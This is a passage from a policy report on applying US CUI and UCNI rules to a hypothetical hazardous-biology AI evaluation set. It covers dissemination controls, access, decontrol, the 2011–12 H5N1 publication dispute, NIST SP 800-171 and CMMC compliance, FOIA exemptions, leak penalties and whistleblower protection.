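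A model developer's safety team could easily meet this standard, but the company might then train its next model on the twelve answers. CAISI would want the agreement to forbid that. However, the rule bars agencies from restricting the handling of CUI more than the program permits, and it defines handling as "any use", so a ban on training might count as an extra restriction. CAISI could perhaps put the ban in a separate part of the contract on rights in data, where it would protect all 300 questions and not only the controlled answers.

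### Narrowing the audience

An agency that wants to share CUI with fewer people has to choose from an approved list of limited dissemination controls. The table applies the National Archives' definitions to the people most likely to want an AI test set. Where the answer is "yes", sharing must still serve a lawful government purpose and comply with the law on which the category is based.

| Marking | Foreign nationals | Contractors | Outside researchers with no contract |
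|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NOFORN (no foreign dissemination) | No | US citizens only | US citizens only |
| FED ONLY (federal employees only) | Only as federal employees or members of the US armed forces | No | No |
| FEDCON (federal employees and contractors only) | Only as federal employees, members of the armed forces or contractors | Yes, for the purpose of the contract | No |
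| NOCON (no contractors) | The marking does not exclude them | No | Yes, unless their employer is a federal contractor |
| DL ONLY (dissemination list) | If on the list | If on the list | If on the list |
| REL TO (release to named countries) | If from a listed country or organization | US citizens and listed nationals | US citizens and listed nationals |
| DISPLAY ONLY | Listed countries may look but not keep a copy | The marking adds no limit for US citizens | The marking adds no limit for US citizens |

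The remaining controls are for intelligence material and lawyers' papers.

Some of these controls would work badly for an AI test. NOFORN excludes everyone who is not a US citizen, including permanent residents, which would rule out many of the people who build and test AI models. FED ONLY would prevent CAISI from sending the marked answer key back to the virologists who wrote it. NOCON lets agencies share with state, local and tribal officials but not contractors. A university reviewer's access to a NOCON file might depend on whether another department of the university had a federal contract.

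DL ONLY, which limits sharing to those on an accompanying list, is the best fit. A list can include three people on a company's safety team and a named foreign expert, while leaving out the colleagues who assemble the company's training data. The Department of Commerce encourages its bureaus to use lists. A list overrides the other limited dissemination controls, but not restrictions in law or regulation. However, someone has to keep the list current, and people in AI change jobs often.

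Only the agency that designated the information may apply these controls, so a company that receives a controlled file and wants to restrict it further must ask that agency for permission. An official who still has significant doubt about a limit after consulting the agency's policy should not apply it. For a file that could help someone make a weapon, most people would probably want the limit applied when there is doubt.

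### Need to know under the nuclear rule

UCNI has the opposite default. Nobody may see it without routine or limited access. To get routine access, a person must need the specific information for official duties or another activity the government has authorized, and must belong to one of the groups listed in the rule. For US citizens, these groups include federal, state, local and tribal employees, contractors, members of Congress and their staff, emergency responders, and members of any organization that has a formal agreement with the government. Companies that need the information to bid for a government contract also qualify.

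The Reviewing Official who marks the document is the first "Authorized Individual" and can grant routine access to others, who can then do the same. Access can therefore spread quickly without headquarters approving each person, but everyone who grants access has to judge whether the recipient needs the information.

People who don't qualify can request limited access in writing. They give their name, address, date and place of birth, and citizenship, say what information they want and why, and certify that they understand the rules and penalties. A senior official weighs how sensitive the information is and how likely the applicant is to pass it on or use it illegally. The official must decide within 30 days or tell the applicant when to expect a decision. Someone with limited access may not share the information with anyone.

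Foreign citizens can get routine access if they work for the federal government or one of its contractors, belong to an organization with a formal agreement, or fall into a few other groups. A senior official can also approve an activity that requires a foreign citizen to have the information. The Secretary of Energy may add conditions for anyone who is not a US citizen. These rules are stricter than unmarked CUI practice but more flexible than NOFORN, which allows no exceptions for a foreign scientist with a good reason to see the information.

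### Who could see version A

Consider four people who might ask CAISI for the twelve controlled answers.

A Top Secret clearance does not help an official at another agency get the answers. If she plans defenses against biological attack, sharing them with her furthers a lawful government purpose, and an uncleared colleague on the same project would have an equally good claim. If she is only curious, CAISI should refuse. If the file were marked DL ONLY, she would need to be on the list. Under UCNI terms, she would need these particular answers for her work.

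**A biologist employed by a contractor** to grade the models' replies also has a clear purpose. FEDCON would let her see the answers for work on that contract but not for her employer's other projects. If she were a Canadian citizen, NOFORN would exclude her. A UCNI-style rule would not, because it gives contractors' employees routine access regardless of nationality.

A university virologist without a contract could be the best person to check whether the answers are right. If the file had no dissemination control, CAISI could send it to him under an agreement, or strongly encourage him to protect it if no agreement were feasible. FED ONLY and FEDCON would both exclude him. Under UCNI terms he could request limited access, but he might wait a month and then could not discuss a doubtful answer with a colleague. This would hamper peer review, since virologists often disagree about why a procedure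 failed.

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's counterpart to CAISI, is a foreign entity under the CUI rule. Agencies may share information with such entities and should encourage them to protect it "to the extent possible". A NOFORN marking would exclude a tester at the institute. A REL TO marking that lists Britain would permit release through established foreign disclosure channels. A DISPLAY ONLY marking would let the tester read the answers without keeping them, although Commerce's current training appears to reserve that marking for the intelligence and defense communities.

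The larger obstacle to sharing the twelve answers with the British tester is their CUI category. CAISI could control them because export law restricts them, but the same law may require a license before CAISI sends them abroad. An agency that relies on export law to control a biology test may therefore have trouble sharing it with its closest foreign partner. CAISI can't restrict the other 288 answers to a dissemination list, because they are not CUI.

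### Challenging a designation

One of the virologists might think that CAISI's official misread an answer and that any textbook contains the same advice. As an authorized holder, she can challenge the designation. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, tell her when to expect a reply, let her explain her reasons and identify the official who will decide. She may stay anonymous, and the agency may not retaliate. The Department of Commerce adds a review by a subject matter expert. A holder can also use this process to report unmarked information that should be CUI.

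If she disagrees with the result, either side can take the dispute to the Archives office that runs the program. A party can appeal that office's decision through the director of the White House budget office to the President. Everyone must keep protecting the information in the meantime. The rule requires agencies to give an expected timetable but sets no deadline, so an agency could still be considering the challenge when the test is out of date.

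Only authorized holders can use the process. Outsiders, such as a scientist whom CAISI left off the list or a journalist who suspects that the agency is hiding a poor test, have to request the records under FOIA instead. Officials are not allowed to designate information as CUI just to avoid embarrassment, but the people most likely to notice such misuse often lack access.

### Ending control

Agencies should decontrol CUI as soon as practicable once it no longer needs protection. They can do so when they decide to publish it, when a holder requests it, or when the underlying law no longer requires control. A release under FOIA also decontrols the information if the agency treats such releases as public. Decontrol removes the special handling rules but does not by itself authorize publication. A leak does not end control, and an agency may not decontrol information to conceal a leak.

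Control can also end automatically. The agency must give a date or event after which holders can treat the information as decontrolled without asking anyone, unless it finds this infeasible. The event must be foreseeable, and any authorized holder must be able to verify it without special knowledge. The rule sets no maximum period of control. UCNI markings have no space for an end date, so a Reviewing Official or the official who handles disclosure requests must decide, based on current guidance, that the document no longer contains UCNI.

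Indefinite control might be reasonable for the floor plan of a plutonium plant, which stays sensitive as long as the plant operates. Test questions age much faster, as Ellison and colleagues found with biology benchmarks. By autumn, every public model may answer a question that only a few experts could answer in January, and a journal may have published the missing step. If the controls continue, outside scientists can't check the old questions for errors, and other evaluators can't learn from them. Staff also spend time protecting material that is no longer sensitive, which may make them less careful with the rest.

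An automatic end date has its own danger. If CAISI wrote "decontrol on January 1, 2028" on the answer key, the controls would end that day even if one of the twelve answers was still the only reliable account of a dangerous procedure. An event might work better, depending on the material:

- **Cyber tasks.** A software vendor's public release of a fix is easy to foresee and verify. It is not a perfect end point, because many users install fixes late.
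- **Questions withheld to prevent contamination.** The event could be a public announcement that the agency had retired the test, provided it had found a legal authority for controlling the questions in the first place.
- **Hazardous biology answers.** The natural event would be the point at which the answer adds nothing to what the public already knows. Deciding that takes an expert, so it probably fails the requirement that any holder be able to verify it.

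A review date would suit the biology answers better than a release date. Every six or twelve months, a virologist and someone who knows the latest models would go through the controlled answers and decontrol those that no longer needed protection. The CUI rule allows an agency to do this but doesn't require it. Export law might keep an answer controlled even after the reviewers had judged it harmless, because an agency can't decontrol information while the governing law still requires protection.

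### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 the government tried to arrange controlled access to unclassified biology research that many scientists considered dangerous. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Fouchier's group had submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's had submitted one to *Nature*.

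The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review the manuscripts. The board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the data that would let others repeat the experiments or make the viruses in another way. In *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the board later described this advice as unprecedented. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board had no legal authority to stop publication or require changes.

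Flu researchers and public health laboratories had good reason to want the missing data, since knowing the mutations might help them spot a dangerous strain in the wild. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded the work, therefore announced on December 20 that the government was setting up a way to give the details to "those with a legitimate need" (NIH, 2011). CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reported that the journals' editors agreed to consider leaving out data only if the researchers who needed it could get it. The redaction therefore depended on an access system that the government had not yet set up.

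In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries, meeting at the World Health Organization, called for full publication. When the board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts, it asked about the access system and learned that the government was still looking for one. Ken Berns, a board member, explained in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international channel for sending the details to the right people, "and no agency was willing to take it on".

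The board then reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. In its public statement, NSABB (2012) gave reasons other than the missing access system. The revised papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse, and new evidence suggested that knowledge of the mutations could improve surveillance. One author had also clarified that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe, not when the animals caught it through the air. The failure to build an access system was therefore one cause among several, and the board might have reversed itself anyway. But Berns's account suggests that redaction was no longer practical by the time the members voted.

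The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2012) listed options for Congress, including federal licenses for researchers who did such experiments or saw the results. Licensing would have settled who was eligible, at least in the United States, but an agency would still have had to run it.

AI evaluators face the same administrative problem. Somebody has to decide who needs an answer key, send it, respond to requests from abroad and remove people from the list when they leave. During the bird flu dispute in 2012, officials were trying to invent a system while two journals waited. The CUI program, whose detailed rule came four years later, now supplies standard markings, agreement terms and a dissemination list, but it doesn't make any agency responsible for giving outside scientists access to hazardous biology. CAISI is an obvious candidate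 to take on that responsibility for AI tests, and it could agree on the list with its partners before anyone writes a question.

Test questions are easier to restrict than the flu papers in most other respects. Fouchier and Kawaoka had done their research to publish it, and laboratories in many countries could have used the results. A test is more useful when few people have seen it, and perhaps a few dozen need the full answer key. Withholding the key also harms researchers' careers less, because they can still publish the method and results, as Götting and colleagues did with their virology test.

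The international difficulty does apply to AI tests. The United States could not order a Dutch laboratory to keep its results secret, and it has no more authority over a test that a British or Chinese group writes. It also could not have forced the journals to redact, just as it cannot force the nonprofit to withhold version B, its privately funded test. It has to persuade the owners of both kinds of test. The journals were willing to withhold the details if the people who needed them could still get them, a reasonable condition that a nonprofit might well repeat.

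The board's experience also suggests that individual answers will be hard to judge. Its 18 voting members had the manuscripts, the advice of flu experts and a classified briefing, and a third of them still disagreed with the majority about one paper. In its November report, the NSABB listed four attributes of H5N1 research that might justify restricting communication: the work produces a strain that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would require little further information and only readily available skills and materials. The first attribute is about new viruses and would rarely apply to an exam. Officials could use the other three almost unchanged to sort version A's answers. The board also thought it might be appropriate to delay publishing a finding until countermeasures were widely available, so the third attribute gives officials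 a reason to review an answer about a particular virus when a vaccine against it becomes available.

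## How controlled information must be protected, and who checks

Once CAISI has decided who may read version A's twelve controlled answers, it has to keep them from everyone else. The CUI rules on paper documents are short and leave much to common sense. The rules on computers are much longer, and the organizations that hold the information do most of the checking themselves. Running an AI test makes protection harder because it sends the questions, and sometimes the answer key, to computers that belong to neither CAISI nor the virologists.

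### Rooms, envelopes and shredders

The federal CUI rule requires holders to keep CUI in a "controlled environment", which is any space the holder considers to have adequate physical or procedural controls, such as a locked office or a floor with badge readers. Unauthorized people must not be able to see the information or overhear a conversation about it. Outside such a space, the holder must keep the document under direct control or behind at least one physical barrier. Under this rule alone, a virologist could take the twelve printed answers home and lock them in her desk.

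The Department of Energy's rule for UCNI covers the same ground.

| | CUI Basic | UCNI |
|---|---|---|
| Use | In a controlled environment, or under the holder's direct control | Under the reader's physical control |
| Storage | Behind at least one physical barrier | In a locked room or container, or another place that keeps unauthorized people out |
| Mail | Ordinary post or a courier, with no CUI marking on the outside | First-class or more secure mail, or a courier, in an opaque envelope for the addressee only |
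| Electronic transmission | Encrypted, unless something else protects the line | Encrypted to federal standards |
| Computers | The moderate baseline on federal systems, NIST SP 800-171 elsewhere | A system that meets federal security policy, or one approved for classified work |
| Destruction | Any method that leaves the information unreadable and irrecoverable | A cross-cut shredder that leaves pieces no larger than a quarter inch by two inches, or an equivalent |

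UCNI gets most of its extra protection from limits on who may have a document. Someone who has one can store it in much the same way as CUI.

### The computer standards

Federal agencies rate their computer systems by the harm a breach would do. The CUI rule rates CUI Basic at least "moderate" for confidentiality, the level at which disclosure could have a serious adverse effect on an organization or individuals. The agency then applies the moderate baseline, a set of nearly 300 controls from NIST's general security catalog. A system that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf also counts as a federal system.

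The virologists' own laptops are not federal systems, so agencies must use NIST SP 800-171 for them. NIST derived this shorter standard from the moderate baseline by leaving out controls that only matter to the government or have little to do with confidentiality. Revision 2 has 110 requirements in 14 groups. Revision 3, published in May 2024, has 97 requirements in 17 groups, but it isn't really lighter, because NIST merged many old requirements and added new ones. Revision 3 also leaves blanks for agencies to fill in, such as how many failed logins should lock an account.

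Some of the requirements in revision 2 would affect the virologists directly:

- Anyone who logs in over a network needs a second proof of identity besides a password. A thief with a virologist's password could not open the answer key without her phone or security token as well.
- The system must keep logs from which an investigator can trace each action to one person, so the group could not share a single account.
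- Encryption that protects CUI must come from a module that has passed the government's validation program. Good encryption software that nobody has submitted for validation does not count.
- The group must wipe or destroy any drive that held CUI before throwing it away or giving it to someone else.

These are ordinary security measures, and a well-run company would take many of them anyway. A small research group would find it harder to meet all 110 requirements and keep the records to prove it.

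### How a contract makes the duties binding

NIST's standard does not bind private organizations on its own, so the government writes it into contracts. The Pentagon has gone furthest, with a standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, that requires contractors to follow NIST SP 800-171 and to require the same of subcontractors who handle the information. According to National Law Review, contractors must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery. Defense contractors must still follow revision 2 of the standard, although NIST has replaced it. According to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a running record kept by a compliance software company, a rule to move them to revision 3 appeared on the Pentagon's agenda in July but was still unpublished in late August.

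For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they complied. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was supposed to change that. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) gives its purpose as verifying that contractors have implemented the measures they already owed. It has three levels:

| Level | For contractors that handle | Requirements | Who was to check |
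|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic ones | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in revision 2 | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | CUI in the most critical programs | 24 more, from a companion standard | A Pentagon assessment center, after an outside firm has checked Level 2 |

The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, defines federal contract information broadly, as information not intended for public release that a contractor receives from the government or generates for it to deliver a product or service. Version A's other 288 answers, which are not CUI, almost certainly qualify while they are on the virologists' computers. The 15 requirements come from a clause that civilian agencies also use, so CAISI can require basic protection for the whole test without finding a CUI category. That protection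 is thin, however. It includes up-to-date defenses against malicious software and limits on who can log in, but not the second proof of identity.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so neither the Pentagon's clause nor CMMC would apply to version A. For the twelve controlled answers, CAISI would have to write NIST SP 800-171 into its own contract. A proposed change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, would give nearly all agencies a standard clause. The government proposed the change in January 2025 and issued a revised version on June 23, 2026.

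The June version gives contractors 72 hours to report a CUI incident, up from eight in the earlier draft. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) reports that the earlier draft also covered suspected incidents. Some companies still think 72 hours is too short, and the Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days. The Chamber of Commerce called the longer window a significant improvement but objected that contractors would still have to report to separate contacts at each agency.

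According to Secureframe, the June proposal also adopts revision 3 and requires cloud services that handle CUI to match the moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud providers. Contractors would attest to their own compliance, with no outside assessor. An evaluation group might therefore have to satisfy revision 3 for CAISI and revision 2 for the Pentagon if it worked for both.

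The rule was not final on October 7, 2026. Procurement lawyers told Starks that it could be finalized by the end of the year, and probably no later than the end of President Trump's term. Because the rule governs purchases, its new clause would not automatically apply to CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, or to the joint research agreement under which Scale AI wrote DualChem. CAISI would have to negotiate similar terms with each partner.

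### The suspension of CMMC

CMMC's first phase, which relied on self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025. The second phase, due a year later, would have required many contractors with CUI to get an outside assessment to win new work. The Pentagon suspended that phase on July 13, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists official reasons including "prohibitive compliance costs", delays in getting new capabilities to the military, and severe shortages of assessors. Contracting officers can now require only Level 1 and Level 2 self-assessments. They must also remove outside assessment requirements from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative change.

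The suspension did not change the security requirements. Contractors must still follow revision 2, report incidents, post their self-assessment scores and affirm their compliance every year. The Pentagon kept the right to inspect some contractors itself. *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, therefore describes the suspension as a big deal with little immediate impact. It adds that the government was sending conflicting signals, because only three weeks earlier it had proposed extending similar duties to civilian contractors.

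A task force had 60 days to review the whole program. Pentagon chief information officer Kirsten Davies said in September that it had received more than 1,100 written responses and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors followed the rules, and Davies agreed that it still had to solve that problem. She wants to replace occasional checks with continuous ones, arguing that "compliance doesn't equal security". Contractors also complained that agencies mark CUI inconsistently.

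The review has so far produced proposals but no replacement for CMMC. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on October 27 that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems. Larger changes would take longer because the Pentagon would have to amend several regulations.

### What compliance costs, and how many comply

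The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, of which roughly $31,000 would go to the assessor and the rest to preparation and staff time. It left out the cost of meeting the requirements, because contractors with CUI have had to meet them since 2017. The Small Business Administration included that cost and estimated a total of up to about $594,000. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives both figures and argues that some critics of CMMC confuse the two kinds of cost.

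Secureframe reports that the Small Business Administration put the cost with self-assessment at about $388,600. By that estimate, suspending the outside assessment saves a small company about a third of the total. The company must still pay the other two thirds, which covers the security and its documentation.

There is little good data on how many contractors comply. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors in 2022 and found that all 10 violated NIST's standards, according to CSIS. The sample is small, and breaking one of 110 requirements counts as a violation, but these were research organizations, the kind that would write an AI test. By March 2026, 1,074 contractors had passed an outside assessment at Level 2, according to Secureframe, out of 200,000 to 300,000 companies in the defense supply chain. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because most of those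 companies probably don't handle CUI and outside assessments weren't yet standard.

Self-reported scores can be badly wrong. The Pentagon's scoring scale runs from 110, for a contractor that meets every requirement, down to minus 203. Secureframe describes LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama that scored minus 170 when government assessors examined it. In June 2026 the company agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had billed the Navy while failing to meet its contracts' security terms. An agency that relies on self-assessment would have trouble telling a group like LOGZONE from a careful one until something went wrong.

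More outside checking would need more assessors. CSIS counted 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. It also cited a warning from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that the Pentagon had not shown this was enough. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) urged the department to address such outside factors before they impeded the program. CAISI would need far fewer assessments than the Pentagon and could inspect a dozen evaluation groups itself. It would probably learn more from those inspections than from signed forms.

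### Where the copies go

Version A's answer key starts out on the virologists' computers and at CAISI. Running the test creates many more copies. Suppose the virologists' contract also requires them to run the test on a company's model, which they access over the internet in the usual way.

A testing program, probably on rented cloud servers, adds the prompt to each question and sends it to the AI company. Encryption protects the question on the way, but the company's servers have to decrypt it before the model can answer. The testing program then saves the model's reply, which leaves the question and the reply on the cloud provider's disks and probably in its backups. Both may also be in the AI company's request logs, which developers commonly keep for a while to look for misuse. A question about growing a virus is the kind that misuse filters flag, and an employee may then read the whole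 exchange.

So far the answer key has stayed with the evaluators. But they often use a second AI model to grade the replies, because experts are slow and expensive, and that model must be given the correct answers. If it runs on another company's servers, the testing program sends that company the key, one answer at a time, and sends it again for every model tested.

| Location | What it may hold | Do the CUI computer rules apply? |
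|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Everything | Yes, the moderate baseline |
| The virologists' computers | Drafts, answer key, transcripts, scores | Yes, if CAISI's contract includes NIST SP 800-171 |
| The cloud provider | The same files and their backups | Yes, if the contract sets terms for cloud services |
| The developer of the tested model | Questions and replies | Only if the developer has agreed to them |
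| The developer of the grading model | Replies and the answer key | Only if that developer has agreed to them |

In this example the questions are not CUI, so sending them to the first developer breaks no CUI rule, but a reply can be CUI. If the model correctly explains a procedure that export law controls, its reply contains the same controlled technology as the virologists' answer, and the company's server has created it for a government test. The status of the developer's log is less clear, because the company keeps it for its own purposes. The log probably still counts as CUI, since the information was created for an agency. However, a developer that has not signed an agreement with CUI terms has no duty under the CUI rule to protect it, though export law might still apply to the developer.

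Nobody can know beforehand which replies will be controlled, so to be safe the virologists would have to assume that CUI may appear on the developer's servers. NIST SP 800-171 applies to every part of a system that processes, stores or transmits CUI, which for a large AI company could mean much of the equipment that runs the model. Cloud companies sell separate environments that meet the federal baseline, and a developer could run a finished model in one. An unreleased model on a research cluster is less likely to be in such an environment, and CAISI particularly wants to test unreleased models.

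The evaluators can shorten this path in several ways. A virologist can grade the answers to the twelve controlled questions by hand, so that they don't go to a grading model. The developer can agree to keep no logs of the test, or to store them where only a few named people can read them. If anyone may download the model, the group can run it on its own secured machines, so no outside company receives anything. NIST's AI evaluation program likewise runs the models that developers submit. Companies will be more reluctant to hand over their most advanced models, because those files are worth far more to a thief than any answer key.

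### The burden on a small group

The Small Business Administration's $388,600 estimate is for a defense supplier, and a group of six virologists with a few laptops might spend much less. But that could still easily be more than an agency would pay for 300 questions. Some groups would turn the contract down, and the agency would be left with large contractors that already have compliant networks and may know less virology.

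Universities have the same difficulty on a larger scale. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked the Pentagon for more flexible requirements and better access to its compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

Version A would be cheaper if CAISI provided the computers. The virologists would log in to a workspace on a federal system, write the controlled answers there and save nothing to their own machines. CAISI would do most of the security work once, for every group it hires, though the virologists would still need training and a private room. Moving the twelve controlled answers to a separate file would also help, because the group could write the other 288 under the 15 basic requirements.

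The group's effort gives it decent protection against ordinary theft. In August 2026, IEH Corporation, which makes connectors for missile systems, disclosed that an attacker had used phishing to get into an employee's email. The attacker could read engineering documents there, and possibly export-controlled information, according to Secureframe's summary of the company's filing. An answer key attached to an email would be exposed in the same way. The controls in NIST SP 800-171 make such theft harder and leave logs that help investigators work out what the thief saw. Some version of these controls seems worth having for the twelve answers, but it would be hard to justify for questions that are sensitive only because publication would spoil the test.

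### Threats outside the standard

CMMC's Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to stop a capable intelligence service, which NIST did not design SP 800-171 to do. CSIS describes them as a defense against "advanced persistent threats", the usual term for well-resourced attackers who stay in a network for months. A foreign government with a weapons program could be interested in an expert-checked answer key. The CUI rule lets an agency and its partner agree on more than moderate protection, so CAISI could ask for some of these measures, at further expense, when an answer seemed to warrant them.

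The standard also does little to prevent misuse by authorized users. A virologist who remembers the twelve answers can repeat them to anyone. A developer with secure servers can still train its next model on the questions in its logs, so CAISI would need a contractual ban on training.

NIST wrote the standard to protect confidentiality, but an AI test also depends on nobody tampering with its files. Someone who quietly changed the grading rules for a few dozen questions could make a dangerous model appear harmless without disclosing anything. Some of the 110 requirements, such as those on malicious software and access, would make this harder. But a group could meet all of them without comparing the answer key it used with the one the virologists approved.

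## What happens when controlled information is requested or leaked

A journalist who wants version A's answer key can request it from CAISI under FOIA, and so can a rival developer, a student or a foreign citizen. None of them has to give a reason. CAISI can't require a requester to keep the key private, so granting a single request amounts to publishing it.

Under the federal CUI rule, an agency must answer a FOIA request by looking at what the record contains and whether a statutory exemption applies, whether or not the record is marked as CUI, so even an unmarked record may be exempt. The CUI banner on the twelve controlled answers is at most a hint that some law protects them, and the agency may still have to release them.

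Even when an exemption applies, the agency has to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016, it can withhold the exempt parts only if it foresees that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if a law forbids disclosure. A requester who is refused can sue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in one such case that the judge reviews the refusal afresh, the agency has to justify it, and courts read the exemptions narrowly. In national security cases, however, judges usually give considerable weight to an agency's sworn account of the harm.

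### Danger alone is not an exemption

Glen Milner, who lived near a Navy ammunition depot in Washington State, asked the Navy for data and maps showing how far an explosion there would reach. The Navy refused under Exemption 2, which covers an agency's internal personnel rules but which lower courts had stretched to include sensitive security information. In 2011 the Supreme Court held in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* that the exemption covers only personnel matters, such as hiring and discipline. The justices accepted that the Navy might have good reasons for secrecy, but said it would have to classify the data, find another exemption or ask Congress for help. At the end of that year, Congress passed a law letting the Pentagon withhold critical infrastructure information.

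Version A's answer key is in much the same position as the Navy's maps. None of the nine exemptions covers information just because it could help someone hurt people, and none obviously covers test questions just because publishing them would spoil the test. To withhold the key, CAISI has to find an exemption that was written for another purpose but still applies.

**Exemption 1** covers information that an official has properly classified under an executive order. CUI is unclassified by definition, so an agency can't use this exemption for a file that is only CUI. The agency can classify a file after someone requests it, but the classification order then requires it to decide on each document separately, under the direction of its head, deputy head or senior official for classification.

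**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects from disclosure. It applies to UCNI because section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act directs the Secretary of Energy to prohibit the unauthorized dissemination of particular kinds of information. The Department of Energy must still check that a requested document contains UCNI and release the rest of the document. A statute passed after October 2009 qualifies only if it expressly refers to Exemption 3, so a new law on AI test material would need to include that reference.

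Export law is less helpful to CAISI than the banner suggests. It protects what companies tell the government in license applications and similar filings, which don't include an answer key that CAISI commissioned. A separate statute lets the Pentagon withhold technical data with a military or space application if exporting it would require a license. The same twelve answers might therefore be exempt in the Pentagon's files but not clearly exempt in CAISI's.

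Two other statutes fit some AI tests better. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts from FOIA details of cyber threats, including software vulnerabilities, that companies share with the government under its terms. An unfixed flaw that a developer's model discovered could qualify. Under the technology transfer law for joint research agreements, an agency can exempt qualifying results from FOIA for up to five years after the partners develop them. Questions written in 2026 would lose this protection by 2031, but transcripts from a 2029 test could keep it until 2034, even though the transcripts repeat the questions.

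**Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government has obtained from someone else. Under a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. NIST's promise to treat submissions to its AI evaluation program as CUI is useful evidence that the government has agreed to keep them private. Transcripts are harder to classify as commercial information obtained from a company because CAISI's staff produce them, although they reveal how a company's unreleased product behaves. The virologists' answer key is a weak candidate for the exemption, especially if their contract lets CAISI publish it.

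**Exemption 5** covers communications within and between agencies that would be privileged in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and officials' discussion of a decision they have not yet made. A CAISI scientist's memo recommending that a test be harder could qualify. The exemption fits the finished test and its scores poorly, because the test is not a recommendation and the scores are mostly facts. An agency also weakens its claim if it sends a document to outsiders who have their own interests in the matter.

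### Penalties for a leak

If someone posts the answers online, the consequences depend even more on the category. UCNI has its own penalties under Section 148, which apply to anyone who violates the rules, whether or not they work for the government. The statute set the maximum civil penalty at $100,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments have raised it to more than $300,000. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to twenty if the person intended to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation.

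The CUI rule has no fines or prison terms. Agencies enforce it through their existing power to discipline staff and the terms of their agreements with outsiders.

| Who leaks the document | UCNI | CUI Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employee | Civil and criminal penalties, and discipline | Discipline, up to dismissal |
| Contractor | Civil and criminal penalties | Contract remedies, such as termination |
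| Someone with no agreement | Civil and criminal penalties, if the document was marked | None under the CUI rule |

The law behind a CUI category may add penalties. A willful violation of the export rules can bring up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine, so a virologist who knowingly sent the twelve answers to a foreign laboratory without the required license could face those penalties. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authorization faces up to a year in prison and loses their job.

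The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from a contractor that knowingly bills under false pretenses. The Navy contractor LOGZONE settled such allegations. The law gives contractors a reason to be honest about their computer security, but liability depends on a false claim for payment rather than a leak. A group that misrepresents terrible security may owe a great deal even if no file is stolen. If an employee leaks the answer key despite perfect security, the group owes nothing under the Act.

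### Whistleblowers

Under the CUI rule, a marking does not determine whether a disclosure is lawful or reduce a whistleblower's legal protection. The main whistleblower statute protects federal employees who reveal evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This protection covers disclosures to the press unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for national defense or foreign affairs.

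Robert MacLean's case shows how far that protection can extend. In 2003 MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the Transportation Security Administration planned to take marshals off certain overnight flights to save money on hotels. The agency later fired him for disclosing "sensitive security information", an unclassified category that is now part of CUI. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for him 7–2, holding that an agency's regulation is not a "law" for this purpose and that the statute behind the regulation did not itself prohibit the disclosure.

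A CAISI employee who revealed that somebody had altered the grading rules to make a dangerous model look safe would have a good claim to the same protection. The protection is less certain for disclosures of UCNI because Section 148, though it also leaves the details to regulations, describes the information it covers more specifically than the aviation statute did.

The virologists would have narrower protection as contractors. The law covers them if they report to Congress, an inspector general, the officials overseeing their contract, law enforcement, a court or their own managers, but not if they report to a newspaper.

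### The order behind the AI review framework

A dispute over a seven-page White House document shows what can happen when the government treats AI information as secret without explaining its status. The document concerns how the government gets early access to models and decides which of them need special treatment, though it isn't test material itself.

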